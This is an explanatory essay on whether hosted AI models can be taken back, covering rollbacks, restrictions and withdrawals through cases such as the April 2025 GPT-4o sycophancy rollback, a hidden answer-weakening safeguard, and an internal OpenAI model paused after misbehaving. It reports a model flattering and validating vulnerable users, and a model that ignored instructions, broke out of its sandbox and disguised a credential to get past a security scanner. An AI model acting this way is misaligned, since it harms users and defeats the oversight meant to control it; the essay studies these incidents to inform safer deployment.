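# How reversible hosted AI model deployment is in practice

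## What it means to take a hosted model back

In hosted deployment, a provider offers an AI model through an app or a programming interface but keeps the model on computers it controls or contracts for. ChatGPT and Claude are offered this way. Every request passes through those computers, so the provider can change the model after release, limit who may use it, or switch it off. Developers and policy researchers often cite this control as a reason hosted deployment is safer than publishing a model for anyone to download.

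When OpenAI opened its first commercial interface in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) wrote that because the later uses of its models were hard to predict, it "feels inherently safer" to release them through an interface than to publish a model "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". The interface was then a private beta for approved customers, and OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live. The provider of a chatbot open to the general public knows far less about its users. OpenAI nonetheless quoted the passage in a later comment to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says more cautiously that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access when someone misuses them.

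### How hosting works

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its maker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, orders releases by how much access outsiders get. Users could reach the image generator Midjourney only through a particular application. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's API also let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, or train it further for their own needs. Meta released Llama 3 as an open-weight model, which means it published the weights for anyone to download and run.

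In a hosted service, the weights are only one part of the system that answers the user. The provider adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests or answers and block those flagged as harmful. Routing software decides which model handles each request. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list all of these among the parts a provider can change without changing the model's public name, and note that the app and the API may run with different settings. Being able to change these parts helps a provider block something quickly, but it also means that restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour.

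To return to an earlier version of a model, a provider needs a snapshot, which is a stored copy that doesn't change. Anthropic puts dates in the names of its older snapshots, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. It also offers a shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the most recent snapshot, so the model behind it can change. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, five document snapshots that a customer can keep using, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. They scored what outsiders can see, so a provider may well keep old versions that it does not advertise.

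Customers have little control over when they stop using a hosted model. A programmer who dislikes the new version of a software library can usually keep using the old one for a while. But with a hosted model, every request fails on the shutdown date, as *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out.

Users often reach a model through a company other than its developer. According to AWS's *Available models*, one of Amazon's cloud services sells the same Claude models as Anthropic's own API, under identical names. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) treats the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it as separate parties, any of whom may cause trouble. A deployer could, for example, lie about which model it is running. Even honest resellers differ in how they serve the same model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's cloud by default applies content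 filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that when several companies host the same open-weight model, its speed, its availability and the amount of text it accepts vary with the host and the time of measurement.

A model can also remain available on a cloud platform for months after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock platform listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere, a Canadian developer, retired a version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock's end date for it was eleven months later. Both retirements were planned, and Abraham and Bucknall give no indication that either developer wanted the copies removed sooner.

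### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the provider's machines. Download sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a real barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who saved a copy still has it, and others can find it wherever someone has reposted it. Fixes are also harder to deliver, because the host of a closed model can update it for everyone at once, whereas people running a downloaded copy may never install the fix.

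*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can no longer do with a downloaded copy of a model: monitor or rate-limit its use, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. Whoever holds the copy can remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. This asymmetry is the central argument for hosting, and it is sound. Even a company that publishes its own weights accepts it in this framework, which it co-wrote. The asymmetry shows that hosting keeps an option open, but not how useful that option will be when someone needs it.

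### What "reversal" can mean

Taking a hosted model back can mean ending access to it, restoring its earlier behaviour, or restoring the world to how it was before deployment. People can easily mistake success at one for success at another.

The simplest way to take back a hosted model is to end access to it. In a withdrawal, the provider ends access for everyone, temporarily or permanently, because of a problem or an order. In a retirement, the provider ends access on an announced schedule, usually because a newer model replaces the old one. Providers call the advance notice deprecation. Both withdrawal and retirement stop new requests, but neither removes what people have already made with the model's answers.

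Restoring earlier behaviour usually means a rollback, in which the provider replaces a newly deployed version with an earlier snapshot, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. A rollback takes more work when the model operates as an agent, a system that takes actions with software tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that recovery may then require the previous configuration, compatible versions of tools and stored memory, and the old routing. If the agent has written to outside systems, someone has to make further transactions to cancel the earlier ones. Some actions cannot be reversed, and the paper recommends identifying those before switching on the new version. A provider can also leave the current model running and apply a safeguard patch, a change to its instructions, training or filters that blocks the unwanted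 behaviour.

Restoring the conditions that existed before a model was deployed takes much more than withdrawing it. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing a system seldom restores them, because habits, records, lost skills and damaged trust outlast the system. The paper's main example is the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Ending the system did not return their money, and government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

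That algorithm was not a hosted chatbot, and officials did much of the damage, so the case cannot show how often withdrawn language models leave similar harm behind. It does show that shutting a system down can fall far short of repairing the harm. Frimpong's other example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is weaker because, as Frimpong concedes, there is no verified account of how the tool affected Amazon's hiring afterward. A deployment's lasting effects are the consequences that continue after access has ended, and neither withdrawal nor rollback directly changes them.

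### Measures short of shutdown

A provider usually has options between doing nothing and shutting the model down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible responses to a dangerous model already in service into five groups.

| What the developer limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Users | Blocking the internet addresses of people who have misused the model |
| Frequency | Capping the number of prompts that a user can send per hour |
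| Capabilities | Filtering out answers that contain malware or viral genome sequences |
| Uses | Prohibiting high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars |
| All access (shutdown) | Microsoft pulling its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days |

Every option listed above shutdown in the table is a restriction, meaning that the model stays in service but the developer withdraws a feature, blocks a use or cuts off a group of users. Developers can combine restrictions. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and agents built on the model soon run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had exempted in advance, such as emergency services. Shutdown also ranges from taking a model off the market to cutting the power or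 destroying the stored files, and a developer can add a ban on redeployment until independent reviewers approve it.

The taxonomy applies only where the developer, or another party upstream of the users, keeps control over access. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for openly released models. They have the same concern about partner companies that hold a copy of the weights, and recommend that developers require these partners to comply with any correction.

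### The claim in five premises

Keeping control is necessary for reversibility but far from sufficient. The claim that hosted deployment is reversible depends on five premises.

1. The provider keeps control. A thief who copies the weights has in effect an open-weight model, and a partner who ignores instructions is not much better. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on running models and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. None of them was adequate against a highly capable state acting as deployer.

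2. The provider learns of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues expect monitoring teams to face more data than they can read, and warn that patient attackers can space out their actions so that nobody connects the alarms. In their scenario of the destabilisation campaign, the company finds out from journalists.

3. The provider is willing to act. Shutdown breaks customers' products, may send those customers to a competitor and can lead to legal claims. Tay and Galactica went quickly, but few other products depended on them yet. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise describes the past cases in which companies cut off or restricted access as responses to comparatively minor incidents.

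4. Acting stops the harm. Someone who loses one model may turn to another, so a good deal depends on the model's uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with it than with the other means available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A safeguard patch can fail in its own way, if users find a new jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block.

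5. What remains is small. O'Brien and colleagues give the case of a user who obtains the design of a dangerous pathogen. If the user has already circulated it, closing the account contains nothing, although a repair to the model can still prevent the next such case. Answers can also live on inside other models, through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

A provider can satisfy the first three premises and still accomplish little, because the last two depend mostly on people outside the company.

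### How much a withdrawal avoids

A simple measure helps to keep different cases comparable. It comes from no published source. Let T be the moment of withdrawal. F is the harm that would follow from T onwards if the model stayed in service, and R is the harm that follows despite the withdrawal, including harm that people do with substitutes. The withdrawal then avoids F − R, which as a share of F is

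1 − R/F.

A value of 1 means that withdrawal prevents all the harm still to come, and 0 that it prevents none.

In an invented example, a hosted assistant gives the wrong dose for a common medicine after a faulty update. If it stayed in service until its planned replacement ten weeks later, 400 more people a week would take that dose, or 4,000 in all. Another 100 will take it whatever the provider does, because they have written the answer down, so F is 4,100. If the provider withdraws the assistant, those 100 still take the wrong dose, and 60 people get the same bad advice from a rival assistant, so R is 160. The withdrawal avoids 1 − 160/4,100, or about 96 per cent, of the harm.

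Suppose a criminal group has used a model to write a program that breaks into company networks. If the model stayed in service, the group would break into 1,000 companies over the next year, 900 with the program it already has and 100 with improvements it would ask the model for. If the provider withdraws the model, the 900 break-ins still happen, and an open-weight model supplies enough of the improvements for another 80. R is 980, and the withdrawal prevents 2 per cent of the break-ins.

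The provider did the same thing in both cases, but most of the harm in the first required new answers from the model, while most of the harm in the second required only a file on someone else's disk. The fifth premise failed for the 900 break-ins, which were already under way at T, and the fourth failed for the 80, which came from a substitute.

The formula also works for restrictions, rollbacks and patches, with R as the harm that follows despite the measure. But it leaves out harm before T, so a provider that waits a year before acting can still score well. Nobody observes F once the model is gone, so whoever ordered the withdrawal can estimate it too high. Withdrawal can also cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. If R includes that harm, the share can fall below zero.

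## Rolling back an update: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By 29 April it had rolled the update back because the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they told it, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that tailors its answers to the quirks of the people rating them without improving the answers.

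Some of the update's effects were more harmful than compliments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat (2025) cited a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and received praise for clarity and self-trust.

The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The account is detailed, but it is a company's description of its own mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, which OpenAI's account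 leaves out.

### From release to reversal

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI. The remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), and the text of his 29 April post comes from Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
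|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 | OpenAI completes the rollout and starts two days of monitoring |
| By Saturday 26 | Altman says the model "glazes too much" (flatters) and promises a fix |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late at night changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts the full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
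| Tuesday 29 | All free users are back on the earlier version, and paying users follow |

OpenAI took about two days from the end of the rollout to accept that the fault was serious. Altman had already conceded the fault by Saturday, and some of the company's testers had felt uneasy before the release.

OpenAI decided within hours to roll back the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by Sunday it had chosen to return to a version from late March. The decision faced few obstacles, since the complaints were public and the update was too new for many customers to have built anything on it.

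OpenAI took about a day and a half to carry out the decision, from changing the system prompt on Sunday night to finishing the rollback on Tuesday. The company says it spread the rollback over 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The new prompt was only a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder quotes, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in the weights and a prompt can't simply turn it off. In a question-and-answer session that VentureBeat covered, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, likewise called system prompts too blunt for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully. Instructing a model to flatter less may also make it less responsive to good new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared models with and without instructions against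 sycophancy and found that this responsiveness and deference to the user tend to rise and fall together. By restoring the old weights, OpenAI avoided having to balance the two over a weekend.

### How several improvements produced a flatterer

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one candidate model.

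OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

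The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the data is useful, but people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how that can happen. One user asked the updated ChatGPT, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

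candid: 0.8 − 0.4w  
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w

At w = 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. Raising w to 0.5 changes those scores to 0.60 and 0.70. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.375, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

OpenAI's real system has more signals, and the company has not published how it weights them. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may have contributed to the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

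OpenAI started the rollback on the Monday, the same day its teams met to work out what had gone wrong. It could act before it knew the cause because going back removed every suspect change at once. This is the main advantage of rollback over repair, but rollback also removes any good changes in the same update.

### Why the review let it through

Before releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI tests it on fixed sets of questions, which it calls offline evaluations, and runs safety tests. Its own experts also chat with the model to see how it feels to use. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

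The offline evaluations of the April candidate looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No deployment test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B test was misleading. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. If people like agreement, a sycophantic model does well on all of these. Four employees told the Times that users preferred this candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it by measuring user approval, so the test was likely to have the same flaw as the training.

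OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Times, however, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees say the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because it was popular with test users, and later called this the wrong decision.

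OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when metrics look good. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations, and in some cases to try new versions on volunteers first. These are ways to catch faults sooner, which OpenAI needed far more than a faster rollback. But a sycophancy test also needs a pass mark. If OpenAI had required only that a new model be no worse than the current one, a model as sycophantic as the late-March version would have passed.

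### What made the rollback possible

OpenAI had an earlier version, internally named GG, ready to run. It had been the default for about a month, so the company knew it worked at full scale.

OpenAI also ran ChatGPT itself, so it could switch every user to a different model without asking anyone. The Decoder notes that outside developers who used the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, too, got whatever model ChatGPT was running. If several cloud companies had been serving their own copies, each would have had to make the change.

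The fault was also easy to see, because one screenshot could capture an absurd answer, and users posted many of them. The outcome looks much less certain if any of these conditions changes.

Users can enjoy a model's faults. The A/B test had already shown that many people liked HH, and Jang said that some found its outgoing, emoji-rich manner creative and even inspiring. HH failed because it overdid the flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made this point in a post that VentureBeat quotes, attributing the uproar to GPT-4o being "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Users would have shared fewer screenshots of a subtler flatterer, and daily use might have risen just as much. The usage data would then have given OpenAI a reason to keep it.

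OpenAI has faced that pressure since. In October 2025, after it had replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

A fault that only a few people could see might have gone on for months. In March 2025, weeks before HH, Altman and other leaders were getting strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Someone slipping into a delusion over weeks of private chats is unlikely to report the chatbot for agreeing. The Times eventually found nearly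 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Two days of monitoring would miss this kind of evidence, though the cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises.

The last condition, an acceptable predecessor, was already in doubt in April 2025. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which includes GG as well as HH. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and coding that it wanted to keep. So it removed HH, the worst version, and kept GG, which had a milder form of the same fault. That choice was defensible at the time. It also shows that a rollback gets harder as a fault gets older, because going back means losing more of the good updates built on top of it.

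### What the rollback did not reach

Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o changed the answers users received from then on, but it could not undo what they had read since 24 April or done in response. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Anyone who really had stopped and took the reassurance seriously needed a doctor or a correction. OpenAI's account of its response mentions no attempt to contact people who had received such advice.

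A faulty update to a product of this size can also reach many vulnerable people in the few days before it is withdrawn. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback. Later in 2025 the company estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share was similar in April, that would be about 350,000 people. This figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed, since many of them may never have raised anything delicate with the chatbot.

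It is harder to establish how sycophantic the restored version was. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether its reporter was a god. The reply allowed for a metaphorical sense but said that no evidence supported the literal one. This is reassuring, but it is only one exchange. *M-CARE* (2026), which describes faults in AI models in the style of clinical case reports, concludes that GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update. But it relies on OpenAI's public communications, and the Times account and Altman's own post both suggest otherwise.

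Later comparisons also suggest that GPT-4o remained somewhat sycophantic. In August 2025, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had made significant progress against sycophancy compared with GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025). In October, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Neither comparison isolates GG, because OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after April.

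Lawsuits over users' deaths bear on the same question, although their allegations are not yet proven. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. They date his final conversation to 11 April, two weeks before the 25 April update, when the previous version of GPT-4o would have been the default. When the family first sued, OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing.

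Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who killed herself on 2 July 2025. It alleges that GPT-4o deepened her dependence on it and dropped its suggestion of a crisis line when she objected. The complaint partly blames the April update. But the sycophantic reply it cites from that month, which sided with her in a quarrel with her girlfriend's mother, dates from 21 April, before the rollout began. Her last conversations took place two months after the rollback. If the transcripts are accurate, much of the behaviour at issue came from versions of GPT-4o that the rollback left in place or that OpenAI released afterwards.

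The measure 1 − R/F, the share of the remaining harm that a reversal avoids, can take account of both the earlier advice and the flawed predecessor. Let N be the number of conversations before the next planned version, h the rate at which the faulty update causes harm in them, and g the rate for the restored version. Let c be the harm still to come from advice that users already have. Then F is hN + c, R is gN + c, and the share avoided is

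(h − g)N / (hN + c).

Suppose a rollback moves a million conversations (N) from an update that causes 10 harms per thousand conversations (h) to a predecessor that causes 4 per thousand (g), and that it cannot prevent another 2,000 harms (c). Without the rollback, there would be 12,000 harms in total. The rollback avoids 6,000 of them, or half. If the predecessor caused no harms, the rollback would avoid 10,000, or 83 per cent.

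These numbers are invented, and outsiders have little chance of replacing them with real ones. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for HH or GG in its two statements on the rollback. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, and the newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o it offers dates from November 2024, months before either version.

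## Withdrawals and feature restrictions that developers chose

A developer can roll back an update only if there is an earlier version that users will accept. A new product often has no such version. If it goes wrong, the developer can withdraw it, restrict it, or leave it running while engineers work on a fix.

In the five cases below, the developer acted without a government order. O'Brien and colleagues report the first two, the shutdowns of Tay and Galactica, and mention no relaunch of either model.

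| Case | Trigger | Launch to action | What the developer removed | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Toxic messages | 16 hours | The chatbot | Nothing recorded |
| Meta's Galactica, 2022 | Invented facts | Three days | The public service | Nothing recorded |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | Three days | The update | The previous version |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Protests over a hidden safeguard | Two days | The hidden weakening of answers | A visible restriction on the same requests |
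| OpenAI's long-running internal model, disclosed July 2026 | The model got round security limits | Not published | Internal access | Limited internal access with monitoring |

### Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use. The public version had extra classifiers. If someone asked for help breaking into software, for example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

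Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models, the most advanced kind, differently from other subjects. These included requests about designing chips for machine learning and building systems that spread training across many machines. According to the original card, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user.

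The card listed three ways of doing this. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model processed it. It could add a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. It is hard to weaken a model this way without breaking it. Early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, and Anthropic reports signs of apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs.

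Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. It could still affect a large share of some customers' requests. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30 per cent of their requests would get a weakened answer (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI laboratories probably send much more than the average customer, so the real share would be lower.

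The stated purpose was to avoid speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but those terms do little to stop the companies most willing to break them.

Anthropic later explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until something gets through, so the developer has to spend time making it robust. A hidden safeguard can be narrower. Anthropic could therefore release the model sooner and, it believed, with very few false positives (harmless requests that the safeguard treats as forbidden).

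This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it has two weaknesses. Customers can't complain about a false positive if they don't know that a safeguard has weakened an answer, so only Anthropic could check that false positives were rare. Anthropic had also announced the safeguard in a public document, so a rival laboratory that read it could compare Fable 5's answers with another model's and work out which requests to reword. Customers whom Anthropic didn't want to stop were the most likely to remain unaware of the safeguard.

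Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protests began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the view that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals.

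By 11 June Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and published a revised system card. Under the new policy, a flagged request in the app goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees which model answered. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can retry with another model in their own code or ask Anthropic to switch models automatically.

Anthropic could make this change quickly because it already handled cybersecurity and biology requests the same way. The change added a notice and also altered what a customer's software received. Before the protests, the software received a poor answer from Fable 5. Afterwards, it received an answer from Opus 4.8 or an error message, which is easier to deal with but can stop a program that isn't prepared for it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes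 the original policy as quietly sending requests to a lesser model, but the original card stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model.

Making the safeguard visible may also have made it less precise. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. According to the system card, Fable 5's visible safeguards triggered a refusal in 20.9 per cent of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, and Opus 4.8 completed the task instead. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Mythos 5. These figures don't isolate the safeguard on AI development, but they suggest that a restriction aimed at a few dangerous uses can also interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

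The restriction itself remained. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Users had little time to judge the visible version, because Anthropic took the model offline on 12 June after a US government order.

Anthropic therefore reversed its own concealment in those two days. The episode is good evidence that a provider can quickly change how a hosted model treats a class of requests. It also shows that customers can get a restriction loosened through public pressure, and that a provider can weaken a model that still appears to work normally.

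### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had withdrawn a model from its own staff. The general-purpose model was designed to work without supervision for very long periods. About two months before the disclosure, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model began to do things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

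In one incident, OpenAI had a model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it instead followed the contest instructions, which asked for public submissions through GitHub. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have blocked outside access. After about an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and submitted its entry. Earlier models had given up when they reached this kind of barrier.

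In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time was not enough, because each step in a long task may look acceptable even when the steps together do something no one would have approved. The company paused internal access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence, can stop the session and alerts the user. It also turned the incidents into new tests. Because the model had become worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, OpenAI trained it to retain them.

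Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have ended every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop.

The new safeguards' success in the replay is weaker evidence that they would stop new kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed them in response to the replayed incidents. The company also acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier behaviour. More encouragingly, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use up to 20 July. That is also the company's own judgement, and its account omits the dates of the pause and the number of incidents.

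OpenAI quickly closed the model's contest entry, but other participants had already seen the training method and used it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the model's submission, including one from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the start-up Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. The method was harmless and even useful, but nothing OpenAI did to its own model could retract it. Closing the entry and pausing access would have come just as late if the model had published something dangerous.

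OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual deployment, in which a company starts with a few users, watches them closely and pauses when something goes wrong. This is mostly fair, because the company could switch the model off without breaking any customer's product and knew where to look for problems. But the model still had effects outside the company, even though only employees had access to it.

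### Holding a model back before release

Delaying a model's release differs from withdrawing the model, because before release the company has no outside customers to cut off and no public answers to worry about. Companies may still give the same reasons for both.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, which was still unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The post also cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused a major training run and other internal work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, but a significant number stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments.

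Counting this as a withdrawal would make the record of taking back deployed models look stronger than it is, because OpenAI did not have to persuade customers to give Astra up. However, an unreleased model is not necessarily contained, as the contest entry showed. Reversibility depends on whether the model can already affect people or systems outside the company, and a model with a way to reach the internet can do so before its official launch.

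### What the cases have in common

In four of the five cases, outsiders could see the problem. They could read Tay's messages and GPT-4o's compliments, check Galactica's claims, and find the passage about Fable 5 in the system card. Nobody had to prove that a particular person had been harmed. The developers acted within three days, when waiting risked embarrassment and few customers yet depended on the new product.

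OpenAI's long-running model is the exception, because the company found most of the problems through its own monitoring. It is also the only case in the table where the users were the developer's own staff, so it is poor evidence that a company would withdraw or restrict a profitable public product as readily.

Microsoft and Meta shut down their models completely, while the later developers kept a service running and had substitutes for what they removed. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o and, eventually, a monitor for its internal model, and Anthropic had Opus 4.8. A substitute makes acting less disruptive, so a developer with one may act sooner, but it also makes it easier to settle for a partial fix.

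None of the five cases involved a developer withdrawing a widely used model months after release because people were using it to do something dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which a company has offered a model for six months with filters that work well. Then someone leaks the weights of another company's model, and attackers use that model to write prompts that get past the filters. The first company bans the users it catches but can't fix the filters fast enough, and its model starts producing dangerous scientific information.

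The imagined company considers keeping access open for customers it has already approved, but realises that attackers could break into those accounts, so it removes the model for everyone. Customers whose work affects safety move to weaker systems or to human operators. The company restores the model only after training and testing new detectors.

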